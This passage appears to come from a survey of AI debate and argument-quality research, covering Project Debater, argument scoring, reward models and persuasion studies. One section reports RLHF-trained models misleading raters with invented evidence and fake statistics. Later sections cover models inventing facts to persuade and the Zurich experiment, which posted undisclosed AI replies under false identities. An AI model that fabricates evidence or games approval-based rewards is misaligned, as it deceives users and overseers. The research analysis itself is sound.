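The fourth module used rules to assemble the speech. It removed weak or repetitive arguments, grouped the rest by theme, and put them into a template that ran from a greeting to closing words. It used 62 routines to rephrase the material. One added a description, such as "an economics professor at George Mason University", for a speaker the audience might not know.

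Across 78 motions, mined arguments made up 42% of the words. People had written or edited nearly 45% of the words in advance, in addition to some of the rebuttals. The knowledge base supplied 27%, and less than 18% was conventional canned text, which is the figure Slonim and colleagues stress.

### The debate about preschool

On 11 February 2019, Project Debater debated Harish Natarajan, a former European champion and world finalist, before an audience in San Francisco. The system argued for the motion that preschool should be subsidised. The motion was not in the training data, but the team had picked it from their test set, partly because they thought it likely to produce a meaningful debate.

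The system cited studies and argued that preschool helps break the cycle of poverty. Natarajan replied that governments have limited budgets and that subsidies would not get every child into preschool. CNN Business (2019) reported that Natarajan answered specific points, while the system's rebuttal seemed more like a continuation of its opening speech. Its best counterarguments came only in its closing statement.

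Before the debate, 79% of the audience agreed with the motion and 13% disagreed. Afterwards, 62% agreed and 30% disagreed. Both figures had moved 17 points in Natarajan's favour, so he won, although VentureBeat (2019) called the result a draw because the two changes were equal in size.

Slonim and colleagues point out that the system could win over at most 21% of the audience, whereas Natarajan could win over 87%. If each had persuaded a fifth of the people not already on their side, the system would have won over about 4% of the audience and Natarajan about 17%. Natarajan would have looked like the clear winner even though the two were equally persuasive. The vote also depends on personal opinions and other influences that are hard to control. Researchers would need to repeat an event like this dozens of times to compare systems reliably, which they cannot easily do.

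The audience also voted on which side had better enriched their knowledge. More than half chose the system and about 20% chose Natarajan. Slonim told Amer that the system did much better than people on this question in almost all its debates. An audience can feel well informed without knowing whether the information is true, so this vote doesn't measure the accuracy of what either side said.

Accounts of the system's other debates conflict. Amer reports that it changed nine people's minds in a debate on telemedicine and essentially swayed the debate to its side. Nature Asia wrote in a press summary of the 2021 article that the system had yet to win a debate.

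### The 2021 evaluation

To test more topics, Slonim and colleagues compared opening speeches on 78 motions. For each speech, 15 online raters imagined themselves in the audience and scored, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that it was a good opening speech for supporting the topic. The raters did not know the speech's source.

The alternatives to Project Debater included a program that summarised several documents, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 trained on debate speeches, and arguments found by the ArgumenText search engine. Project Debater scored higher than all of them. Expert human debaters scored slightly higher than Project Debater, and the difference was statistically significant.

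In one comparison, people checked that arguments mined by Project Debater were valid and on the right side, and these were strung together into speeches. Raters still scored the full system higher, even though nobody had checked its arguments in this way. The likely reason is the rest of the speech, including the hand-written openings and the arrangement by theme.

To evaluate the later stages of a debate, 20 raters read the system's opening speech, a human expert's opposing speech, and the system's second speech. They then rated how strongly they agreed that the first speaker was "exemplifying a decent performance in this debate". The average rating was above the neutral score of 3 on 75 of the 78 motions and at least 4 on 50 of them.

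This is evidence that the system could usually sustain a debate, but it does not show how close the system came to a human debater. Slonim and colleagues compared the system only with simple controls, such as replacing its second speech with one on a different motion. The raters also read the speeches instead of hearing them, and did not see the closing statements.

Neither question asked about factual accuracy, and the article reports no test of it. The tutorial's examples of failures include a mined sentence about global warming spreading the "malaria virus", although a parasite causes malaria. A rater who didn't know that, or didn't mind, could still have judged the speech good.

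The researchers also studied the system's errors on another 36 motions. Most speeches, including the good ones, had isolated errors, such as an argument for the wrong side, an irrelevant point or a sentence that made no sense out of context. In the worst-rated debates, the same kind of error could recur throughout. On a motion to increase the use of artificial insemination, the system brought in arguments about livestock. On whether to subsidise athletes, it focused on their health problems and only partly addressed the subsidy.

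The system also produced less text for the worst-rated debates, averaging 793 words compared with 1,496 for the best-rated ones. It discarded low-confidence sentences, which left little material on topics that newspapers had rarely discussed.

Slonim reports that the system could look for alternatives to the topic, which helped it move from surrogacy to adoption. The same method could lead it to propose global cooling as a "welcome alternative to global warming", or homicide as an alternative to suicide.

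### Outside the comfort zone

Slonim and colleagues argued that chess, Go and similar games are in AI's "comfort zone", whereas debate is in "a territory where humans still prevail". They gave four reasons:

- A game has a clear winner, so a program can learn from its results. A debate often does not.
- A game has well-defined moves whose value a program can often calculate. Debaters have too many possible moves to list.
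- A program can win a game with tactics nobody understands. A debater has to persuade people, who need to follow the argument.
- Many games come with large collections of past play. Structured records of debates were too scarce to train a system on.

They also presumed that a single model trained to do the whole task would not be able to debate.

Language models made that last prediction out of date within a few years. In the Touché contest on retrieval-augmented debate, a program receives the debate so far and a set of retrieved arguments, and must write the next reply. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) describes a system that uses a general language model for this. The same team's earlier entry tried six models, which performed well but tended to be verbose, the opposite of Project Debater's problem. People no longer prevail in every form of debate either, since *AI out-persuades expert humans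 in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters.

A single model also avoids a weakness of Project Debater's design. *Which Side Are You On?* (2024) points out that when a system consists of separate components, a mistake in an early component can spread to later ones and grow. For example, if the stance classifier labeled an opposing argument as supporting, the speech-writing module would present it as support.

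Language models have largely removed two of the other obstacles. They learn to argue from general text, so they need far fewer records of debates. They also write speeches that people can easily follow, though people may still be unable to check those speeches.

### Calculating the value of an argument

Researchers have made some progress on calculating the value of a move. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, limited the choice to four actions: propose a claim, reinforce one, attack an opponent's claim, or answer an attack. Before the debate, their system, TreeDebater, builds a tree of possible arguments, in which each argument's branches are the counterarguments to it. It then calculates how strong an argument x will be after k further replies:

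f_k(x) = f_0(x) − γ × (the highest f_{k−1} among the counterarguments to x)

Scoring models estimate f_0, the argument's strength before anyone replies. The discount γ reflects the possibility that the opponent might not pursue the point. The formula assumes that the opponent will choose the most damaging reply.

Suppose the claim that the city should subsidise preschool has an initial strength of 0.8, and γ is 0.5. One counterargument, that the families who use preschool are richer, has a strength of 0.6. Another, that the money would do more good elsewhere, has a strength of 0.4. Looking one reply ahead lowers the claim's strength to 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5.

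Now suppose the city's side can answer the counterargument about richer families with the lottery study, which also has a strength of 0.6, but has no answer to the one about money. The counterargument about richer families falls to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the one about money, at 0.4, is now more damaging. The claim is therefore worth 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 when a debater looks two replies ahead. The debater should prepare the lottery study and then look for an answer about money.

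The result resembles Dung's framework with degrees of strength. It has a similar limit, because the initial scores estimate an argument's impact and don't depend on whether the lottery really happened.

People compared TreeDebater with Agent4Debate, an earlier system of several cooperating language models. When both used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, people preferred TreeDebater 1.5 times as often as Agent4Debate for single speeches and 3.5 times as often for whole debates. To keep speeches within the time limit, TreeDebater estimated how long each draft would take to say and adjusted the word limit until the speech fit.

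### Who decides the winner?

Wang and colleagues still had no objective way to decide who had won, and defined the winner by the same before-and-after vote as IBM. They distinguish competitive debate from debates meant to find a correct answer, the kind alignment researchers want to use for training and oversight.

Other researchers used a language model to judge debates. *R-Debater* (2025) describes a system that retrieves and reuses past arguments, and reports that this system beat Agent4Debate on every dimension of an automated evaluation. In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) used a model judge for a much longer form of debate. They criticised Project Debater's format as extremely short and noted that no other tournament used it. Their system, DeepDebater, takes part in American policy debate, in which two teams give eight speeches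 about a specific plan and rely heavily on quoted evidence.

DeepDebater draws on more than three million pieces of evidence from school and college tournaments. Each has a quotation, its source and a "tag" summarising what the quotation is meant to show. Some copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, search for evidence and draft an argument, and another reviews the draft and sends it back for changes. Roush and colleagues kept IBM's division of labour but replaced most of its specially built components with instructions to a general model.

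Five experienced debate coaches scored three of DeepDebater's arguments and three written by people, without knowing which were which. The researchers ran the experiment three times. Scores are out of 5.

| What the coaches judged | DeepDebater | People |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.32 | 3.65 |
| Accuracy of the claims | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Whether the tag matched the quotation | 4.81 | 4.05 |

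Unlike IBM's raters, the coaches judged accuracy directly. This is an improvement, but the sample was small, and a debate coach will not always know whether a claim about economics or medicine is true. The third row is easier to trust because a coach could compare the tag with the quotation beside it.

DeepDebater also won 17 of 20 simulated debates against material written by people, according to a Gemini judge. People contributed only an opening speech for one side of each debate, and no person answered DeepDebater live, so the result does not mean that it beat human debaters.

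Roush and colleagues then gave the same 20 transcripts to other judges. DeepDebater's win rate was 80% with Claude and 83% with GPT-4.1, although one verdict per transcript cannot produce 83%. The similar results show that the outcome did not depend much on which company's model was the judge, but the judges could all be wrong in the same way, since the models may share the same preferences. The Gemini judge often praised the quality and density of DeepDebater's evidence, so a system that fitted in more quotations may have had an advantage.

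A better test would compare model judges with people, and Project Debater's evaluation provides data for this. It included more than 600 speeches, each scored by many raters. Researchers have since used these speeches to test 23 language models as judges, and found that some agreed well with individual raters. But the ratings record whether people thought a speech was good, so even a model that matched them perfectly might miss factual errors in a speech.

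## Can a machine judge how good an argument is?

Raters gave each of Project Debater's speeches a single score, so nobody could tell whether a speech had earned a 4 for its evidence or for its organisation. Other researchers have tried to score such qualities separately.

### Fifteen scores for one argument

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveys theories of good argument from Aristotle onwards and combines them into one scheme with three main qualities: cogency (logic), effectiveness (rhetoric) and reasonableness (dialectic, the use of discussion to settle disagreements). Each is divided into narrower qualities. Those labelled "local" concern the argument's own premises, and those labelled "global" concern the wider discussion.

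Suppose a mother writes to the newspaper: "At three, my daughter hid behind my legs when anyone spoke to her. After a year of preschool, she reads to her little brother every night. Which child on our street doesn't deserve that? The city should subsidise preschool." The last column of the table shows how a careful reader might score this letter, from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

| Quality | What it requires | Annotator agreement | Mother's letter |
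|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises | 0.44 | 1 |
| Local acceptability | Premises worth believing | 0.46 | 3 |
| Local relevance | Premises that bear on the claim | 0.47 | 2 |
| Local sufficiency | Premises that together justify the claim | 0.44 | 1 |
| Effectiveness | Persuades the audience | 0.45 | 3 |
| Credibility | Makes the author seem worth believing | 0.37 | 3 |
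| Emotional appeal | Stirs feelings that open the audience to the argument | 0.26 | 3 |
| Clarity | Plain, unambiguous language that keeps to the issue | 0.35 | 3 |
| Appropriateness | Language that suits the issue | 0.36 | 3 |
| Arrangement | Presents its parts in the right order | 0.39 | 3 |
| Reasonableness | Helps resolve the issue acceptably | 0.50 | 1 |
| Global acceptability | The audience accepts that such arguments belong in the discussion | 0.44 | 2 |
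| Global relevance | Helps people reach a conclusion | 0.42 | 2 |
| Global sufficiency | Answers the objections one would expect | 0.27 | 1 |
| Overall quality | | 0.51 | ? |

The letter is moving and easy to believe, but one child's progress cannot justify a citywide subsidy, and the mother doesn't mention the cost. Its overall score depends on the reader's purpose. A campaign manager choosing a letter for a leaflet might give it a 3, while an official planning the budget might give it a 1.

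The agreement figures come from three annotators who scored 304 arguments from debate websites on every quality. The statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does. Each figure is for the two annotators who agreed most, so it overstates agreement among all three. All three gave the same overall score to only 44% of the arguments. In an earlier trial with simpler guidelines, seven of the researchers scored 20 comments, and their agreement was no higher than 0.22 on any quality.

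Most of the arguments ignored the other side. The lowest score for global sufficiency went to 231 of the 304, and only one got the highest. That argument opposed a ban on plastic water bottles and pointed out that compostable bottles could replace plastic ones.

The fifteen qualities do not include truth. Wachsmuth and colleagues explain that theorists replaced truth with acceptability because it is often unclear whether a premise is true. If readers had no reason to doubt a well-written report of the preschool lottery, it could therefore score 3 on every quality, even though the lottery never took place.

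Programs can learn some of these judgements. Wachsmuth et al. (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, trained programs to predict all fifteen scores from an argument's text alone. They had moderate success on most qualities and found rhetorical ones the hardest, but they warned that a length bias in the data made the results less reliable.

### Asking questions instead of giving marks

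Unlike a low score, the critical questions that come with argumentation schemes show people what to check. The philosopher Douglas Walton developed a set for appeals to experts. In the scheme for expert opinion, if E is an expert in a field, E asserts A, and A belongs to that field, then A is plausibly true.

Suppose the city official's AI adviser cites an economist, Dr Lim, who says that a preschool subsidy would pay for itself. *Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) lists Walton's six questions, which the official could apply like this:

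- Expertise: how credible is Lim as an expert?
- Field: does Lim study education, or exchange rates?
- Opinion: what did Lim actually say, and does it imply that the subsidy would pay for itself?
- Trustworthiness: is Lim personally reliable, or does a preschool company pay for the research?
- Consistency: do other experts agree?
- Backup evidence: what evidence is Lim's statement based on?

Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, argues that laypeople should question experts, not just decide whether to trust them, because they tend to defer too much. Moti Mizrahi had argued that appeals to experts are weak, citing evidence that experts do only slightly better than chance. Walton objected that Mizrahi reduced the scheme for such appeals to "E says A, therefore A" and ignored its other premises. Walton's objection is only a partial answer, because the other premises help only if a layperson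 can check them.

A critical question works much like an undercutting attack, because it casts doubt on the argument without showing that the claim is false. But if every question suspended an argument until someone answered it, an AI critic could block any conclusion by continuing to ask questions. Walton describes a computer system, Carneades, that deals with this by separating assumptions from exceptions. An assumption needs support as soon as someone questions it, but a critic who raises an exception has to provide grounds for it.

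Language models can write critical questions, though not reliably. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which systems from 13 teams each wrote three questions about each of 34 passages, mostly from debates. A question counted as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage. The winning system wrote 69 useful questions out of 102 (67.6%), compared with 54 for the organisers' better baseline. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which later models have surpassed, to write eight candidate questions for each passage and pick three.

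Some failures were basic. In one passage, Hillary Clinton talked about a trade agreement without naming it, and many systems made up which one it was. When a debate moderator accused Donald Trump of lying, many wrote questions that challenged Trump instead of the moderator's argument.

Three of the top four teams improved their systems by including Walton-style schemes. The schemes also made the questions more alike, so the winning team used them for only half of its candidates. Other teams found little or no benefit from schemes.

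### Which of two arguments convinces more

People find it easier to compare two arguments than to score one. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, collected 1,052 short arguments from two debate websites, covering both sides of 16 issues. Existing beliefs strongly affect persuasion, so they paired each argument with others on the same side of the same issue to keep raters from simply choosing the side they agreed with. For each of the 16,927 pairs, five online workers chose the more convincing argument or called a tie, and wrote a short reason. The researchers told them not to judge whether the arguments were true.

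One pair of arguments was about compulsory physical education. The first, which was poorly spelled, was that 112,000 people had died that year from lack of physical activity. The second was that some children, especially rich ones, understand nothing else. Four of the five workers chose the first, and one gave its use of statistics as a reason, though the workers didn't have to check the figure.

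Pairwise choices produce a ranking only if they are consistent. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits. Habernal and Gurevych tested for this by adding the choices to a graph one at a time, starting with the most reliable, and dropping any that completed such a cycle. Leaving out ties, they dropped about 35 of the 400 choices on each side of an issue, so people's choices mostly fitted a single order.

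To rank the arguments, they drew an arrow from each argument to every argument it had beaten and applied PageRank, Google's original algorithm for ranking web pages. PageRank in effect follows arrows at random and measures how often it arrives at each argument. Since the arrows lead from winners to losers, the arguments with the highest PageRank are the least convincing.

They then trained programs to predict the choices, testing each time on one side of an issue that the program had not seen. A standard classifier with about 64,000 features, such as word pairs, readability and spelling, was right 78% of the time, and a neural network 76%. A good human worker reached 93%, though that worker's votes had helped determine the right answers. The test was easier than real disagreement would be, because the researchers had removed ties and inconsistent choices.

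### The longer argument usually wins

In *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge*, Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky (2017) tried simply choosing the longer argument, which requires no training. This was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the classifier with 64,000 features. Length was slightly better than the classifier at ranking the arguments. The two also did well and badly on the same topics, with a correlation of 0.96, so the classifier had probably learned little besides length.

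Potash and colleagues also tried to measure factual support by comparing each argument with Wikipedia articles. Choosing the argument more similar to Wikipedia was right 76% of the time. This may not show that facts matter, because 38,000 random articles worked as well as 30 articles on the relevant topics. The similarity score added up values for every word, so long arguments may have scored higher regardless of their content.

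Their best program reached 82.5%. It did so while ignoring the order of the words, so it could not have followed the reasoning.

Length is a fairly reasonable guide to the quality of these arguments, which ranged from 10 to 110 words. The workers' most common reasons for choosing an argument were that it had more details, facts or examples, and a longer argument has room for more of these. Relying on length becomes a problem when a program is rewarded for convincing people, because it can add words more easily than it can find facts.

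### The same choices as a training signal

Developers train reward models on choices much like those of Habernal and Gurevych's workers. A formula turns the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring one, so a lead of 1 means 73%. The formula relies on the assumption Habernal and Gurevych tested, that if answer A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. The model therefore cannot represent a circle of preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

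Suppose raters choose the longer of two answers 77% of the time, and the reward model can detect only which one is longer. The best fit scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.77/0.23), or about 1.2. Training would then reward the language model for writing longer answers, whether or not the extra words helped.

A single number also discards most of the fifteen qualities. If half the raters choose the mother's letter because it moves them, and half choose a dull but careful summary of several preschool studies because it justifies its claim, the two get equal scores, just as two identical answers would. If 73% choose the letter, its score is higher by 1, but the reward model has no record that they chose it for its emotional appeal.

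The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this formula in 1952. Reward modelling did not take it from argument research, and Habernal and Gurevych didn't use it. For an influential 2017 paper on preference training, Paul Christiano and others asked people to compare video clips of simulated robots and computer games, so research on convincing arguments had little bearing on their work. That research became relevant once developers used the method to train models that write.

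### When training rewards approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes wrong answers harder to detect. In one task, a small language model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 words and word fragments, and argued for its answer. Raters had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program and students had ten minutes to test it.

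The table shows how often raters accepted answers that were wrong.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. The raters had not become lazy either, since the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. In the reading task, the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. One rater agreed with a wrong answer about academic publishing because of its made-up economic statistics.

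In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the experiment's code. During training on the reading task, the model was given only the beginning of each story, about a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, this was too little to answer at least 86% of the questions. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model, which received none of the story, could not have rewarded it for doing so.

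Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in the second of the three set-ups and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but put the problems back, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the study with human raters or retrain a model on the other two set-ups.

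*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts, and that withholding the story from the reward model simulates human raters who have no time to read it.

The critics are right that the experiment is poor evidence about ordinary preference training, in which developers would try to give the model the information it needs. But the raters were misled, so the experiment is still good evidence of what can happen when a model cannot find the right answer and the reward depends on how an argument sounds. The reward model was in much the same position as Habernal and Gurevych's workers, who judged how convincing an argument was without considering whether it was true.

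Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study of answers to programming questions as evidence that raters tend to favor long-winded answers. They also describe another 2023 study, in which a model trained on users' upvotes wrote longer and worse answers. In discussing related work, they don't mention Potash and colleagues' 2017 result or any other research on argument quality, and researchers in this line of work rediscovered the length effect.

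### Models as judges

Replacing human raters with language models would save time, but model judges are also biased. Several teams in the critical-questions contest used a model to select their best questions, and every team that added a selection step reported that it helped. Several also found that their classifiers labelled too many questions "useful". *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025), the study that produced the contest's data, had found the same bias. One team had two models debate whether a question was useful and a third model decide. This worked less well than asking a single model, partly because the debating models mixed up their sides.

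The contest's automatic scoring had the opposite bias. It compared each new question with a list that people had already labelled, and gave no credit to a question unlike any on the list. Scoring against known good answers can undervalue a system that finds new ones. The eventual winner scored 50.0% by this method, behind another team's 61.8%, and came first only after the organisers read the unmatched questions themselves.

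Developers can check a model judge for length bias by adding sentences to an argument that only repeat its premises and seeing whether the verdict improves. They should also test a version that instead adds a new reason of the same length, which a good judge should reward. Some researchers set word limits for critics in debate training, which prevent a model from winning by length but not by tone or invented statistics.

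### Scoring each quality separately

Some reward models, and many of the rubrics that developers give to model judges, now score several qualities separately, which is a fair reply to the complaint about single scores. A rubric that scored sufficiency and emotional appeal separately would show why the mother's letter did well. Wen and colleagues asked raters only whether an answer was correct, and suggested that future work test whether raters are harder to fool when they give more detailed feedback.

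Separate scores may still carry much the same information. In Wachsmuth and colleagues' data, the correlation between cogency and effectiveness was 0.81. Effectiveness correlated much less with emotional appeal, at 0.31, partly because most of the arguments made little use of emotion. The logical arguments may really have been more persuasive, or a good overall impression may have raised every score. Either way, a reward model trained on these scores would have few examples of persuasive but illogical arguments, and could learn to treat the two qualities as one. Developers would need to add examples like the mother's letter.

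Training also usually combines the separate scores into one number. Suppose the careful summary scores 3 for cogency and 1 for effectiveness, and the letter scores 1 and 3. With equal weights, both average 2, so the combined score again fails to distinguish them. A developer could instead require a minimum cogency score before counting effectiveness. The letter would then fail, and the summary would pass regardless of its effectiveness score.

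Even that rule would not catch invented evidence. A reward model that was not given the story could have awarded the made-up publishing statistics full marks for relevance and sufficiency. Walton's question about backup evidence is a better addition to a rubric, provided the judge has the source and must find the supporting passage before awarding any marks.

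## What changes people's minds, and how is it measured?

Habernal and Gurevych's workers chose the more convincing of two arguments, but nobody asked them whether either argument had changed their minds. Persuasion is a change in belief or action that a message causes, whether or not the message is true. To measure it, researchers have to compare people's beliefs or actions before and after the message, and allow for changes that would have happened anyway.

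Suppose 200 residents rate the preschool subsidy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a text. Half read the mother's letter, and their average rises from 50 to 58. The other half read about gardening, and their average rises from 50 to 52, perhaps because answering twice made them think. The letter's effect is 8 − 2 = 6 points, whereas a researcher without the gardening group would have reported 8.

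### Deltas on ChangeMyView

ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, has its own measure of persuasion, the "delta" (Δ). A user posts an opinion with the reasons for it, and other users argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a delta and explains what changed. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) analysed 18,363 of these discussions and set aside another 2,263 for testing.

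In busy discussions, the first two people to reply were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Some back-and-forth with the poster helped, but only about one in 3,000 challengers who replied five times succeeded, and none of the 129 who replied more often did. An exchange may run long because the poster is hard to persuade, so these figures don't show that challengers should give up after four replies.

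To study wording, Tan and colleagues paired each successful reply with an unsuccessful one from the same discussion that used similar words, then had a program predict which had succeeded. The most useful features came from comparing the reply with the original post. For example, if a reply to a post opposing the preschool subsidy contains 50 different content words (such as "tax" or "school", but not "the" or "of"), and ten of them also appear in the post, the overlap is 10/50 = 0.2. Successful replies tended to have less overlap in content words, possibly because they introduced new information, but more overlap in words like "the" and "of".

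A program that used only these overlaps was right 65.1% of the time on the test pairs, compared with 59.6% for one that used the words of the replies. Length alone gave about 60%, and Potash and colleagues published a similar result a year later. When Tan and colleagues cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one, length was no longer any use, but the overlaps still worked almost as well as before.

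Tan and colleagues do not claim that any of these patterns cause persuasion. A challenger who deliberately avoided the poster's vocabulary, for example, might go off topic. The researchers also tried to predict which posters would change their minds. People shown pairs of posts did no better than chance, and the best program did only slightly better.

The delta's advantage is that the person who was persuaded awards it to a particular reply. But posters on this forum have agreed to consider changing their minds, and even among them, about 70% of those in busy discussions did not change their view. A delta also doesn't record how much the poster's view changed or whether the change lasted, and a poster can award one for a false argument as easily as for a true one.

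### Who is listening

Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) complained in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* that computational work had neglected the audience. They asked online workers for their views on topics such as the death penalty, then showed each worker either a balanced summary by experts, a factual exchange from an online forum, or an emotional one. The workers then answered the same question again.

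People who began with extreme views changed by 0.43 points on average, and those who began closer to neutral changed by 0.51. The balanced summaries changed views more than either kind of exchange. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper describes a slider from −5 to 5 but defines extreme views on a scale from 1 to 5. The summaries also presented arguments for both sides, so a change after reading one was not a move towards any particular conclusion.

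Lukin and colleagues also measured personality and found that conscientious people responded more to emotional exchanges. For agreeable people, the paper's abstract says emotional arguments worked better, but its introduction says factual ones did.

In 2018, Esin Durmus and Claire Cardie found that voters' stated political and religious views on an online debating site mattered more than the debaters' language in explaining whom the voters found convincing. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) describes a program that learned a profile of each audience member from their reactions to debates. The profiles correlated with political affiliation, which the program was not given.

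The listener could matter in two ways. Some people may be harder to persuade whatever the argument, or different arguments may work on different people. Only the second gives a persuader a reason to tailor the message.

### Tailored letters and donations

Ehud Reiter and colleagues had already tested tailoring in a clinical trial, described in *Lessons from a Failure* (2003). Their system used each smoker's answers to a questionnaire to write a letter encouraging them to quit. The trial had 2,553 participants. After six months, 3.5% of those who received a tailored letter had stopped smoking, compared with 4.4% of those who received a standard letter and 2.6% of those who received no advice.

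The number of people who quit differed by only seven between the two letters, so the trial does not show that tailoring did harm. But it also gave no evidence that tailoring helped. The trial set a demanding standard by measuring whether people quit instead of what they thought of the letters.

*Persuasion for Good* (2019), by Xuewei Wang and colleagues, also measured behaviour. They paired online workers for 1,017 conversations, in which one tried to persuade the other to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. The researchers labelled the strategies persuaders used and related them to the listeners' personalities, as a step towards a chatbot that could adapt its appeals. They chose a charity because they wanted a socially useful goal, but warned that others could misuse such a system and argued that users should know when they are talking to a chatbot.

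That safeguard may be too weak. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. Disclosing the chatbot's purpose works better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 UK policy issues tested. The researchers had picked issues on which chatbots were known to be persuasive, so the reduction might be smaller on others.

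### Anthropic's readers and OpenAI's raters

Durmus later joined the AI company Anthropic and led its 2024 study of persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with a claim, read a short argument for it and rated their agreement again. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, changed participants' views about as much as arguments written by people. The models' arguments were most persuasive when their instructions allowed them to invent facts.

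OpenAI used ChangeMyView to measure persuasion. At the time, its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for assessing dangerous capabilities, covered persuasion along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In the system card for its o1 model, OpenAI (2024) calls the forum an established resource for persuasion analysis and cites Tan and colleagues' paper.

For this test, models wrote replies to existing posts. Outside raters then read a post with either a model's reply or a persuasive human reply, and scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 of these evaluations, OpenAI reported that a randomly chosen reply from o1, or from any of the other models tested, had about an 80–90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI considered anything above 95% clearly superhuman, and rated o1's persuasion risk "Medium".

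OpenAI clearly drew on the older work, since it cited that work and used the same forum, but it did not use the delta to score the models. The raters had not written the post and may never have held the opinion in it, so their scores measure how persuasive a reply looked to a third party. For example, a rater might admire a reply about the preschool lottery that the original poster, who was worried about the cost, would have found irrelevant.

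The system card also doesn't mention controlling for length, which Tan and colleagues did. If the models wrote more than the people did, that may explain some of the models' advantage.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories that its Preparedness Framework tracks, so the framework no longer required a persuasion rating for each new model. OpenAI said it would handle the risk in other ways, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse.

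### The Zurich experiment

OpenAI had a good reason to use outside raters, because collecting real deltas would have required posting its models' replies on the forum. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there between November 2024 and March 2025 without telling the forum's users.

Their accounts appeared to belong to ordinary people. Some replies were written as if from personal experience, such as that of a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some replies, a language model first guessed the poster's age, gender and politics from that person's earlier posts. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI replies won deltas three to six times as often as human ones.

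When the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, they objected that nobody had consented and that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content. Reddit said it would make formal legal demands. The researchers said that the question was important, that they could not have tested it realistically if users had known, and that they had read every reply before posting it. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

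Posters on ChangeMyView had invited other people to challenge their views but had not agreed to take part in an experiment, although the researchers were right that people may behave differently when they know they are in one. The false identities also made the results harder to interpret. A poster who gave a delta to a supposed trauma counsellor may have been trusting the counsellor's invented experience, so the deltas can't show how persuasive the arguments would have been if their author had been described honestly. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) later examined the persuasive tactics in these replies.

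Studies with paid volunteers can measure, with consent, whether the listeners themselves change their minds, but they may still involve some concealment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants agreed to take part but were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI system.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The largest of these studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

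GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word text, and about 40% of its effect remained a month later. Using personal information about the participant added only 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method of doing so added more than one point. Like the stop-smoking trial, this suggests that persuaders gain little from tailoring, though the models had at most a short profile and the participant's own account of their views.

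The most effective instruction, to provide facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when a model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions based on storytelling or moral values were less effective. The models made more checkable claims when told to use facts, and the conditions with more claims were generally more persuasive.

Many of the extra claims were wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The table shows how several other changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

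| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model chooses each reply (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling a Llama model to invent information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

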